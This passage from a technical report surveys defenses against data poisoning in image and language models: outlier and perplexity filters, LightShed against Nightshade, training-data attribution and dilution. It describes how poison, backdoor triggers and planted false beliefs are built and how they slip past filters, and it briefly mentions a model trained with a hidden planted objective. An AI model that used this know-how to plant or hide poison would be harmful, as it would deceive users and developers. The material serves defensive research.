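Each of these filters treats unfamiliar samples as suspicious. A model predicts a picture badly if it has rarely trained on anything similar, so an unpoisoned photograph of an unusual medical device can have a high loss. If an alignment model hasn't learned the device's name, its score can't show whether the caption is right. The photograph's gradient may also be unusual, since the model still has a lot to learn from it.

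Shan and colleagues warn about this when discussing the loss filter. Clean samples in large image datasets are so varied and noisy that many have a high loss, and the unusual ones tend to be important for generating unusual subjects. The researchers expected that removing these samples would significantly harm the model, but they did not measure the harm or report which concepts the wrongly flagged samples came from.

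The overall false positive rate would not show this harm. If rare subjects make up 1% of a dataset, a filter could wrongly flag 60% of their clean samples and 9.5% of all other clean samples, and the overall rate would still be about 10%.

The developer could limit the damage by comparing each sample with others of similar rarity, so the filter removes the most suspicious tenth of the samples about rare subjects instead of 60% of them. This would turn the filter into a frequency-aware defense, and it would need the same entity counts that the detector for sudden clusters uses. It wouldn't protect a concept whose planted samples look more normal than its legitimate ones.

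### Perplexity for text

For text, the usual equivalent of a loss filter flags passages with high perplexity. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, tested it on an attack that made a classifier label negative film reviews as positive whenever they contained a chosen phrase, such as the title of a James Bond film. The poisoned examples did not contain the phrase. An algorithm had replaced their words one at a time, which produced odd sentences like "J flows brilliant is great".

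The researchers used GPT-2 to rank 6,970 training examples, 50 of them poisoned, from highest perplexity to lowest. The top 622, about 9% of the data, contained only 18 of the 50. This is roughly four times as many as a random selection would contain, but someone would have to read about 35 examples for every poisoned one found. Complicated sentences that were not poisoned also had high perplexity, including a reviewer's remark that began "appropriately cynical social commentary aside".

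Measuring each training example's distance from the misclassified reviews worked better for much of the poison. The defender still had to inspect 1,555 examples to find 42 of the 50 poisoned ones, and had to know the attacker's phrase first.

These results are from 2020, and a modern language model would probably be better at telling clumsy sentences from complicated ones. But an attacker who writes fluent prose can get past both a perplexity filter and a quality filter.

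The false claim itself barely affects the perplexity of a whole page. If one word on a 600-token page is a thousand times less probable than the true word would have been, the page's perplexity rises by only about 1.2%. For a famous subject, a developer could look for single words that are improbable in context, such as the wrong capital of France. This doesn't work for the clinic, because a model that has never learned who owns it assigns the true name as low a probability as the false one.

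### Isolated images in CLIP's training data

A more recent filter searches datasets of image-text pairs for samples in unusually empty parts of a model's embedding space. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) tests it on CLIP, which is not a generative model but learns from the same kind of data. Most of the attacks planted backdoors that made CLIP label any image containing the trigger (a small patch or other visual pattern) as a banana.

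The developer first trains CLIP on the untrusted data and computes an embedding for every image. The filter then compares each image with a random batch of about 2,000 others. Let *d(x)* be the distance from an image *x* to its 16th nearest neighbor in the batch. The suspicion score of an image *q* is

score(q) = average of d(q) / d(o) over the 16 nearest neighbors o

A score of 2 means an image is about twice as isolated as its neighbors. Poisoned images lie close to each other because they share a trigger, but far from clean images. If they make up 0.01% of the dataset, a batch of 2,048 contains 0.2 of them on average, so a poisoned image is usually the only one in its batch and looks isolated.

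For the patch trigger, the filter could catch 95% of the poisoned images while flagging only 0.25% of the clean ones. Across the 2.3 million training pairs, it would still flag about 5,750 clean images along with roughly 220 poisoned ones, or about 26 false alarms for each poisoned image found.

Poison with accurate captions is much harder to find with this method too. When the attacker added the patch only to pictures whose original captions already mentioned bananas, the filter had to flag 11% of clean images to catch 95% of the poison. With a different type of image encoder, it had to flag 79%, although the attack also worked much less often with that encoder.

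Huang and colleagues also removed the most suspicious 10% of the data, using a refined version of the score, and retrained the model. The success rate fell from 100% to zero for the patch attack and from 95% to zero for the attack with honest captions. The highest remaining success rate was 15%, for an attack with several triggers and targets. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, changed little. After the patch attack, for example, it fell from 17.0% to 16.2%.

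This is a far better result than any of the filters had against Nightshade, but we can learn little from it about rare subjects. Removing 10% of the data discarded about 230,000 pairs, or roughly 1,000 for each poisoned image in the patch attack. Some of these were worthless, such as placeholders for pictures that were no longer available. The researchers tested the retrained model on seven standard sets of images, which mostly cover common things like animals and food. The closest to a test of rare subjects was a set of specific car models, but accuracy on it was only about 1% even before the filtering, so it could hardly have fallen.

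A clean image of a rare subject will usually be the only one of its kind in a batch, just as a poisoned image is. If the dataset has 40 pictures of a certain lighthouse, the chance that a batch with one of them also contains another is about 3%. The filter may still keep the lighthouse picture because it resembles pictures of other lighthouses, but a photograph of a rare skin disease or a deep-sea animal may not resemble anything else in its batch.

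Limiting this filter to one suspected concept could also backfire. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues raised the share of poison in the dataset to 10%. Each batch then had about 200 poisoned images, which were no longer isolated from one another, and the filter did not separate them from clean images much better than chance. Comparing each image with its 256th nearest neighbor, instead of its 16th, fixed the problem. But if a rare concept has 50 clean images and 300 poisoned ones, the clean images are the minority and may look like the outliers. The developer should therefore draw batches from the whole dataset even when checking only one concept.

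The filter also found a problem that apparently nobody had planted. The most suspicious images in the original dataset included pictures of a birthday cake with numbered candles, which appeared 798 times with the same caption. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a visual pattern from them and added it to unrelated pictures. A publicly available model then matched those pictures to the cake's caption 99% of the time. So such a filter can be worth running even without an attacker, as long as someone checks the flagged images before deleting them.

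### LightShed and known perturbations

If the developer knows which tool made the poison, a filter can look for that tool's traces instead of for unusual samples. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi et al., 2025) used publicly available protection tools, including Nightshade, to make poisoned images and trained a detector to recognize the pattern of pixel changes. The detector identified 99.98% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones in the test. Even if its actual false positive rate were 0.01%, a dataset of 500,000 images would give 50 false alarms, compared with 50,000 at a rate of 10%.

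LightShed can also repair the images. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), it converts an image into a representation that suppresses the subject and amplifies the added pattern. It uses this representation to estimate the pattern, calculates a detection score, and subtracts the pattern from the image.

This approach suits rare concepts much better than a search for outliers. The detector responds to traces left by a poisoning tool, so an unusual but clean image should pass. Repairing poisoned images is better still, because a Nightshade image starts as a real picture with a matching caption. If the repair works, 300 poisoned images of a lighthouse become 300 clean ones, which lowers *p* and raises *c* at the same time.

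The detector's main limitation is that it has to learn from examples. Foerster and colleagues found that a single model could recognize several protection tools, but it might miss the pattern left by a sufficiently different tool. It also can't detect ordinary pictures with false captions, because they have no added pattern. An alignment filter catches most of those, so the two methods complement each other.

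Newer methods may work without knowing which tool was used. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can defeat such perturbations, and warns that this will probably get easier as the models improve. A developer could pass every image through one of these models before training. With a rare subject, the risk is that the editing model fills in details based on its training data and makes an unusual lighthouse look more typical, though this is a guess.

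Another option is to keep all the pictures and change how the model learns from them. Styborski and colleagues did this for textual inversion, a way of teaching an existing model a new subject from a small set of pictures. They compressed the pictures to weaken the pattern added by the poison, trained only at the higher noise levels, where the pattern has less effect, and made the model ignore the background. Against six kinds of poison, the results were about as good as with clean pictures. Keeping every picture is valuable when there are only a few, but this method can't correct a picture that shows the wrong thing.

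### Artists who use Nightshade

Many artists see removing Nightshade's changes as the attack. Shan and colleagues propose the tool as a way for owners to protect their work from companies that train on it without permission. Artists can ask to be excluded through opt-out lists or instructions to crawlers, but compliance is voluntary and hard for them to check. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the five days after its release. Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that hinders the imitation of an artist's style, have almost nine million downloads combined, according to the University of Cambridge.

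LightShed is meant to warn that these tools offer less protection than artists believe, and to help build better ones. Its project page offers the code only on request and for research.

A developer who detects a Nightshade image can exclude it from training, or repair it and train on it. Shan and colleagues point out that excluding it gives the artist what they wanted, since the tool then works as a request not to train. Repairing it overrides that request. The developer can't tell from a filter whether an image came from an illustrator protecting their drawings or from someone sabotaging a competitor's product, so they need to check who published it and whether the publisher allows training.

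### Poison with accurate captions

Some poisoned pictures have accurate captions and no hidden pattern of pixel changes. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) added small logos to ordinary pictures and left the captions unchanged. Their software finds a place where a logo would look natural, such as a backpack, and redraws that area with the logo in the style of the picture. A model trained on enough of these pictures adds the logo to its own images even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

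The attack works because a model learns to reproduce things that keep appearing in its training images, whether or not the captions describe them. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained a model on pictures that all contained the same toy, with captions that didn't mention it. When they prompted it for scenes such as a campfire, the toy appeared in every image.

Jang and colleagues designed the pictures to be hard to detect individually, and the filters above would likely struggle with them. The caption still describes the picture, so the alignment score should hardly change. A small logo on a backpack is normal in a photograph, so it probably wouldn't raise the loss much either. Replacement captions might help if they mentioned the logo, because the model could then associate the logo with those words instead of adding it everywhere. But a captioning model may well omit such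 a small detail.

The poisoned captions never name the brand, so counting captions that mention it would not reveal the attack. The evidence is that one logo repeats across otherwise unrelated pictures. A developer could search for small objects that recur unusually often, but some legitimate logos also appear in thousands of photographs. The real sign above a restaurant's door may appear in 40 of its 50 pictures, and a filter that removed repeated details would remove one of the few things that distinguish that restaurant from others.

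## Tracing a suspicious model belief to its training documents

If poisoned documents get past every filter, the developer may not discover them until after training, when someone notices a false answer. The developer can then use training-data attribution to trace that answer to the documents that caused it. This method doesn't require predicting what poison looks like, but it can't start until someone has noticed a problem.

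Suppose a language model tells users that a small maker of boat heaters recalled its products after a fatal fire. There was no fire and no recall. The training data contains 30 honest pages about the company and 250 planted ones, all worded differently, on five new websites. It also contains 40 pages about an unrelated car-parts firm with the same name, which did recall a heater a few years ago. The developer's investigator doesn't know any of this yet.

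### Checking that the belief is real

Language models often make up answers about obscure subjects, so a single false answer may not come from any training document. The investigator should ask about the company in perhaps 20 different ways and avoid questions that assume the answer. For example, "What is the company known for?" is better than "Why did the company recall its heaters?", which assumes a recall and can lead the model to invent one.

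Asking the same questions about 20 similar firms also helps. If the model reports recalls at half of them, it is probably guessing. If it describes a fire at this company nearly every time, with the same year and harbor, but rarely describes one at the others, it probably learned the story from documents, though this doesn't show that anyone planted them.

### Searching for matching text

The simplest way to rank training documents is by the words they share with the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between an OLMo model's answer and its entire training data. For the largest model the tool supports, the training data contains 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

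The tool relies on infini-gram, a search engine that stores a suffix array. This array lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. Because the list is sorted, each comparison halves the part left to search, so searching 4.6 trillion positions takes about 42 comparisons. If the exact phrase isn't there, the search ends where it would have been, and one of the two neighboring entries matches the most words from the start of the phrase. A single lookup at each position in the answer therefore finds the longest matching passage that starts there.

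OLMoTrace keeps about one passage for every 20 tokens of the answer, choosing long passages with unusual words. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them with BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. For answers averaging 458 tokens, finding passages and retrieving documents took 4.46 seconds on average, on one machine with no GPUs but 40 terabytes of fast storage. For most web pages, the user can see the original URL.

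The limit of ten documents is a problem if 250 planted pages share a phrase, because the tool then picks ten of them at random. The investigator can instead use infini-gram directly to retrieve every page with the company's name, which gives 320 pages here. At two minutes a page, one person could read them all in about 11 hours. Reading 100,000 pages about a famous company would take more than a year and a half of full-time work.

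Rewording makes word-for-word matching much less useful. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets of more than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. Each renamed variable breaks a long match into short pieces that many files share. Paraphrasing the false pages would break matches in the same way, though nearly all of them would still need to name the company.

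Some poison doesn't contain the name, like the film reviews that Wallace and colleagues planted. In another experiment, they added 150 examples that never mentioned "Apple iPhone" to about 50,000 Reddit comments and fine-tuned a small language model on the result. Nearly 20% of the text it then generated from the prompt "Apple iPhone" was negative. A search for the phrase would have found none of the 150 examples. But this attack only changed the general tone, and it would probably be much harder to teach a model about a particular fire at a particular company without naming the company.

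Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document is not necessarily a cause of the answer or evidence that the answer is true. A model could have produced a common phrase without training on the page that the tool displays.

### Estimating influence

Influence functions try to estimate cause directly. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, give the standard formula for the influence of a training document *z* on a test text *x*, here the question together with the false answer:

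influence(z, x) = −∇ℓ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ℓ is the model's loss on a text. The training gradient, ∇ℓ(z), describes how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change the loss on the document, and the test gradient, ∇ℓ(x), does the same for the false answer. (The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication works.) *H* is the Hessian, a table that shows, for every pair of parameters, how the slope of the average training loss in one changes as the other moves. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push on the parameters into the distance they would move. They move far in directions that barely raise the loss on the rest of the training data, and only a little in directions that raise it sharply.

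The formula calculates how the loss on the false answer would change if the document had slightly more weight in training. Read from right to left, it first uses the training gradient and the inverse Hessian to find how the parameters would move, then uses the test gradient to find how that movement would change the loss. A negative result means that the document makes the false answer more probable, though some papers reverse the sign.

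Suppose a model has a single parameter, with a training gradient of 2, a Hessian of 4 and a test gradient of 3. The influence is −3 × (1/4) × 2 = −1.5. If the document is one of 1,000, removing it changes its weight by −1/1,000, so the formula predicts the loss on the false answer will rise by 0.0015.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian would have 49 billion billion entries, so practical methods approximate it. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately and estimates that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables, one for the signals that enter the layer and one for the gradients at its output. It then corrects the estimated curvature in each direction. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 280 trillion entries with two tables of 17 million each, plus the corrections.

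Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC on models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. Influence patterns varied considerably with model size, so they were unsure how far their results applied to the larger model behind the assistant whose answers they were studying. An investigator who substitutes a small model to save compute faces the same uncertainty about the larger one.

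TrackStar makes it possible to score an entire pretraining set. It uses random projection to compress each document's gradient into a shorter list of numbers, which roughly preserves how similar the gradients are, and corrects the result with an approximate Hessian. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used it on a model with 8 billion parameters and a dataset of 160 billion tokens, comparing each question with all 365 million training passages. Calculating the gradients takes roughly as much computation as training on the data once more, but the developer can store them and reuse them for later questions.

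### Tracing through internal activations

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that gradients spread over billions of parameters are too noisy to identify the responsible examples. Their method, RepT, instead uses the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute as they process a text.

For each example, RepT takes two lists of numbers from one layer. The first is the activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarize the prompt. The second is a gradient for the first token of the response, which shows how the activations would have to change to make that response more likely. RepT joins the two lists and scores each training example by how closely the direction of its combined list matches that of the list for the false answer.

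Li and colleagues tested RepT by fine-tuning three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on partly poisoned data. In the two tests with planted facts, 100 of 1,000 examples were false. The false examples replaced silver's symbol, Ag, with sodium's, Na, in one test and Canada with Korea in the other. The models repeated the planted errors on 78% to 87% of new questions. In the backdoor test, 250 of 5,000 examples had the trigger "TY" and a response with altered sentiment, and the backdoor worked more than 99% of the time. The table shows how many planted examples ranked in the top 100 in the fact tests and the top 250 in the backdoor test.

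| Test | RepT | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Ag replaced by Na | 94–98% | 39–53% |
| Canada replaced by Korea | 88–92% | 34–45% |
| Backdoor | Nearly 100% | 5–8% |

A random ranking would score 5% in the backdoor test, so the other methods, which all use parameter gradients, were hardly better than chance.

RepT can also score individual tokens. When a model answered that the element with atomic number 47 is "Na", the method highlighted the word "Na" in the planted examples. This could help when an attacker adds a comment to a long article, because the developer could delete the comment and keep the article.

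These results are impressive, but the fact tests were easier than the boat heater case. The 900 honest examples were a random selection of general instructions, so few of them were probably about silver or Canada, and a method could score well just by recognizing the subject. That would not be enough in the boat heater case, because the company also has 30 honest pages of its own. All the tests also used fine-tuning data, in which every example has a prompt and a response. A web page in a pretraining set has neither, so a developer would have to decide which tokens to compare. Li and colleagues did not test this.

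*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) reports quite different results with a 1-billion-parameter model. For each of 66 invented facts, each method searched 5,473 training examples for those that expressed it.

| Method | What it compares | Share found in the top 50 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Words | 35% | Not reported |
| RepSim | Activations | 38% | 67 seconds |
| Influcoder | Output of a small model trained to imitate gradient rankings | 46% | 7 seconds, plus 462 for setup |
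| GradSim | Parameter gradients | 49% | 889 seconds |
| LESS | Parameter gradients, adjusted | 50% | 2,607 seconds |

Parameter gradients did best in this test, with LESS first. The test doesn't evaluate RepT directly, because RepSim compares activations without their gradients. But LESS was one of the methods that did badly when compared with RepT, so the best method seems to depend a lot on the test.

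### Influential documents that don't state the claim

The documents that most influence a claim are often not the ones that state it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked three influence methods by retraining GPT-2-type models on controlled selections of data. High-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always have the property the researchers were looking for.

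*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) describes a similar finding from the TrackStar study. An influential example can support an answer by making a name or a type of relationship more familiar to the model. For the boat heater company, the top of the list might include news reports of recalls at other firms, because they teach the model what a recall story looks like. Deleting them would remove honest information and leave the false claim in place.

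The methods also disagree with one another. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models, ranking 1,000 random documents for each. The rankings from gradients had almost no correlation with those from text embeddings. The paper also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same type.

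This disagreement is less damaging for the investigator than it sounds, because most of 1,000 random documents have nothing to do with any given question. Two methods could rank the irrelevant documents differently and still agree on the pages about one company, though the study did not test that case. The study does show that a method that needs little compute is a poor substitute for a compute-heavy method of another type, and Schoenegger and Roth suggest combining them.

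For simple facts, plain text search may be a good place to start. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, propose DABGO, which trains one copy of the model slightly towards an answer and another slightly away from it, then ranks training passages by how much the loss differs between the copies. They tested it on a small model trained on Wikipedia summaries by training the model for one more step on the 20 highest-ranked passages and measuring how much the probability of the answer changed. It changed by 77% with passages chosen by DABGO, 68% with BM25, a text-search method, 10% with a version of TrackStar, and 9% with random passages.

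### Grouping the suspects

The investigator now has 320 pages that mention the company's name and some influential pages that don't. Sorting the 320 by source and date is more informative than any method's ranking of them.

| Source | Pages | Sites | First crawled | Pages that mention a recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sites with no other history | 250 | 5 | Within three weeks | 250 |
| Company site, dealers and boating forums | 30 | 14 | Over nine years | 0 |
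| Pages about the car-parts firm | 40 | 22 | Over twelve years | 9 |

The first group looks planted, but the third could plausibly explain the belief too, because the model could have confused the two companies. Influence scores might help separate these explanations, but a more direct test is to remove each group and see which removal changes the answer.

This step depends on the provenance record. If the developer kept only the text of each page, the investigator would have no record of where the 320 pages came from and would have to identify the planted ones from the claims in them, since near-duplicate software would miss these reworded pages.

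### Why single-page scores fail

The exact effect of a group of documents is the difference between the model's loss on a text after training with the group and after training without it. According to *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse et al., 2026), both gradient-based and representation-based methods implicitly assume that the group's effect equals the sum of the individual documents' effects. This assumption fails when many documents make the same claim.

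To see why, suppose that the model's probability of repeating the false claim equals the local poison share. With 250 planted pages and 30 honest ones, this is 89.3%. Removing one planted page lowers it by only 0.04 percentage points, because 249 other pages still make the claim. Summed over all 250 pages, these individual effects predict a drop of 9.6 points. But removing all the pages together lowers the probability by 89.3 points, more than nine times as much.

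In this simple model, removing one honest page raises the probability by 0.32 points, about eight times as large as the change from removing a planted page. A method such as DABGO, which ranks pages by the size of the change and ignores its direction, could therefore rank the 30 honest pages as the top suspects.

Repetition may lower influence scores in another way. Once a model has learned the false claim well, it predicts the claim's words with high probability, so they contribute little to a page's gradient. A word predicted with 99% probability produces a gradient at the model's output about a fiftieth as large as one predicted with 50% probability. Each of the 250 pages could then have a low score because the model learned the claim so well from all of them together. Some methods partly solve this problem by scaling all gradients to the same length.

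*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation. Its influence scores may miss redundant sentences that have a measurable effect only when the whole group is removed. The study checked its method by training 270 models with different groups of data removed, which was feasible because the language model had only 67 million parameters.

Some newer methods learn from groups of documents instead of single ones. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each and used the results to train AirRep, a method that gives more weight to the most relevant examples in a group. They then tested how well different methods predicted the results of retraining on other subsets. On a scale where 100 is perfect, AirRep averaged 26, which is clearly better than the best gradient method's 18 but still far from reliable.

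STRIDE also uses subsets, but it trains small add-ons that imitate the effect of training on each subset, then infers which examples explain the differences. This method assumes that only a few examples matter for any one answer. Its largest experiment used 1,000 subsets drawn from 11.4 million examples. Dagli and colleagues estimate that identifying 50 influential examples takes about 617 subsets, ignoring a constant factor. Their formula gives about 2,700 subsets for 250 examples, so planting more pages might also make them harder to trace this way.

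These problems don't arise if the investigator has already grouped the pages by source and date. The investigator can then treat the 250 pages as one unit and estimate the effect of removing them all.

### Removing documents and retraining

The investigator could train four versions of a model, one on all the data and three that each leave out one set of pages: the 250 suspicious pages, the 40 pages about the car-parts firm, or 250 random pages. If the story of the fire disappears only when the suspicious pages are left out, those pages caused it. If it disappears only when the pages about the car-parts firm are left out, the model confused the two companies. Training results vary randomly, so each version needs several runs.

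The test should count how often the model repeats this particular story, because removing the pages won't supply the correct facts and the model may still make up something else about the company. Removing only the top 100 planted pages could give a misleading result, because 150 would remain and none of the genuine pages contradict them.

Recent experiments give mixed evidence on whether removing influential examples works. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to find the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. For each of four models, they selected 2.5% of the data, then deleted those examples or doubled their weight. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of what the influence scores predicted.

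Rewriting the responses in the selected examples instead changed the models' behavior much more, and more than rewriting random examples did. The influence scores had evidently found relevant examples but failed to predict the effect of deleting them. However, a model can learn a general habit like declining to answer from many kinds of examples. A story about a fire at one small company has far fewer possible sources, so deletion may work better in that case.

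Matlin and colleagues also discuss Coalson and colleagues (2025), who traced toxic output from a model with 160 million parameters to its training documents. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores did not separate toxic passages from common words or from unusual words in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues instead suppressed about 2% of the tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. This is further evidence for tracing harmful passages instead of whole documents.

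Berdoz and colleagues had more success with removal. They retrained a small model on literary texts after removing the 20, 50 or 100 passages that DABGO ranked highest for a generated text. These passages made up at most 0.6% of the data. Removing them raised the loss on that text more than removing passages chosen by BM25, TrackStar or an embedding method. But they tested only four generated texts, and a rise in loss doesn't show that the model would stop repeating a false claim.

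### Computing costs and access to the data

Computing time depends mainly on how many documents the investigator has to score. In a test with 5,000 training examples and a fully fine-tuned model of 7 billion parameters, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140 hours. At those rates, scoring the 320 pages about the boat heater company would take under two minutes with RepT and about nine hours with LESS. Scoring all 3.2 billion documents used to train the OLMo model would take RepT about 30 years on the same hardware. Storage is also a problem, because one uncompressed gradient for the fine-tuned model takes up 25.1 gigabytes.

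*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that preparing EK-FAC took more than an hour even for a very small model, with about 1.6 million parameters.

The removal test is by far the most expensive step for a large model because it requires several complete training runs. A developer could run it on a smaller model, but that model might not learn the false claim. The developer could also take an existing model that doesn't make the claim and train it briefly on the 250 pages. If that model then repeats the claim, the pages are enough to teach it, though this doesn't prove that the original model learned it from them.

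For most commercial models, only the developer has the training data, but anyone can download and search the data for the OLMo models. A business that fine-tunes someone else's model can trace errors to its own examples but not to the pretraining data. The boat heater company could find the 250 pages with a web search and report them, but it couldn't show that a particular model had trained on them.

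### Someone has to suspect the belief

Tracing suits rare concepts better than most of the defenses covered so far. For a company with 320 pages, a name search cuts billions of documents to a few hundred, which makes every tracing method practical. A famous company would have too many pages to read in full or to score with the slower methods.

But people also ask about obscure companies less often, and those who do may not know that the answer is false. The owner of the boat heater company would notice if they happened to ask, but a customer would probably just buy a different heater. By the time someone notices the false claim, it has done harm, so tracing limits how long an attack lasts but doesn't prevent it.

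In a 2025 auditing game, teams examined a model with a deliberately planted objective, and those with access to the training data found the objective. This is somewhat encouraging, but the teams were investigating one model that they had reason to suspect. An objective can also affect many of a model's answers, while a false belief about one company affects only the answers about that company.

A developer could look for such beliefs by asking a model ten questions about each of a million entities. Generating ten million answers is feasible, but checking them requires a trusted source for each entity, which obscure subjects tend to lack. Starting with the entities whose page counts have suddenly grown, and checking whether the model now repeats the claim that the new pages share, would be more practical. This still wouldn't find a backdoor unless the developer happened to use the trigger.

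## Diluting the poison with trusted data

A developer can also leave the planted documents in the training set and add accurate ones until the false claim is in a small minority. Dilution doesn't require recognizing the poison, so it can work against planted pages that read like ordinary prose.

Adding *x* honest examples to the *c* existing ones lowers the local poison share to *p*/(*p* + *c* + *x*). To bring the share down to a target *s*, the developer has to add

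x = p(1 − s)/s − c

The table applies this to a clinic with 50 honest pages and 250 planted ones. The last column assumes that a filter has already removed 90% of the planted pages and none of the honest ones.

| Target share | Honest pages to add against 250 planted | Honest pages to add against 25 planted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | None |
| 10% | 2,200 | 175 |
| 2% | 12,200 | 1,175 |
| 1% | 24,700 | 2,425 |

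To keep planted pages at 10% of the total, the developer needs to add 9 honest pages for each additional planted page. For a 1% target, the developer needs to add 99. Filtering first reduces the number of honest pages needed for dilution by at least a factor of ten. A company with 100,000 honest pages needs no dilution for either target, because 250 planted pages would make up only 0.25% of the total.

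It isn't clear how low the poison's share must be. For images, Nightshade reached a 90% success rate when the poison count was about 2% of the clean count, so even a 2% share may be too high. For text, Krestnikov's baseline is a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data. If such a model drew its answers at random, a 10% share would mean one false answer in ten. If it always gave its most probable answer, any share below 50% would be low enough. Both figures hold only if every page supports or contradicts the disputed claim, and most clean pages about a clinic do neither.

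### Finding 2,200 honest pages

The web probably doesn't have 2,200 more unpoisoned pages about a small clinic. The developer could draw on licensed reference works, repeat the pages it already trusts, or have a language model rewrite those pages.

Reference works are reliable but contain few documents about any one subject. A medical encyclopedia might have one article on a rare disease and nothing on a local clinic. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues sorted the parts of The Pile, a public collection of training text, by how easily an outsider could add false information. They classed PubMed's papers and abstracts as stable and Common Crawl as vulnerable. PubMed supplied most of the mentions of medical concepts, but specific medication names were among the rarest terms. Giving PubMed more weight in training would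 multiply the trusted examples of a rare drug, though there are few to start with, and would not help protect a local clinic that PubMed never mentions.

Training on each of the clinic's 50 genuine pages 45 times would bring the planted share down to 10%. The developer would have to add the copies after deduplication, which would otherwise remove them. The 45th copy of a page probably teaches a model less than a new page would, and repetition makes the model more likely to memorize the wording.

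Repeating whole pages also does little to protect a claim that few of them mention. If only two of the 50 pages mention the clinic's license, training on each page 45 times gives 90 true statements about the license against 250 false ones. Planted text then makes up 10% of the training text about the clinic but 74% of the statements about its license. Reducing that 74% to 10% would require training on each of those two pages 1,125 times.

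A language model could write 2,200 differently worded pages that mention the license, but the claim would still rest on two sources, and the pages would repeat any mistake in them. If the developer relied on the clinic's own website and it listed an old address, thousands of pages could repeat that address, whereas scattered honest errors would partly cancel out. The developer should label the new pages as synthetic in the provenance record so that a later rule doesn't count them as independent sources.

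Rewriting can also remove the true claim. If true claims survived rewriting at the same 65.3% rate as the claims Graf and colleagues planted, the developer would need about 3,370 rewrites to get 2,200 useful ones, or would have to check each rewrite for the claim.

The direction in which a page states a fact may matter too. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) tested whether models, including OLMo2-13B, recognize a fact equally well in both directions. The models recognized facts more readily when they ran from a common entity to a rare one than when they were reversed. Direction made no significant difference when both entities were common. Most pages about a clinic run from the rare name to common ones, as in "St. Mary's Clinic is in Denver", so 2,200 of them may help less than expected. Planted pages probably run the same way, which makes the net effect hard to predict. Writing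 the honest pages in both directions takes little extra work, but the study didn't test whether it helps.

### Clean data about other subjects

General clean data is much easier to find, but hardly any of it concerns the target. If 50 of every billion documents are about the clinic, a random sample of clean data would need 44 billion documents to include 2,200 about the clinic. That is more than ten times the size of the final Olmo mix.

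Nightshade tested how further training on general clean data affects a poisoned model. It poisoned a version of Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 images, then trained it further on random clean images. After 200,000 of these, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. Only about 200 of those clean images would show a concept as common as "dog", which appears in 0.1% of images, and most likely none would show a lighthouse that appears in one image in 10 million.

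A model can still gradually forget a planted behavior during further training. Souly and colleagues tested this on a 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints. They planted a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German after a trigger phrase, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens.

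The backdoor worked almost every time at first, and its success rate then fell slowly. How fast it fell depended on how the researchers had spread the poison through the earlier training. One version of the backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers compared only three versions and drew no conclusion about the cause.

In another run, they planted the backdoor with five batches of poison near the end of the model's original training schedule. As the model then trained on clean text, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text, so each further drop took several times as much text as the last. The model also quickly stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which made the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

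### Examples that contradict the planted behavior

Training examples aimed at the bad behavior weakened it much faster than clean pretraining did. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. The clean pretraining used at least 1.7 million passages, though the two kinds of training also differed in other ways.

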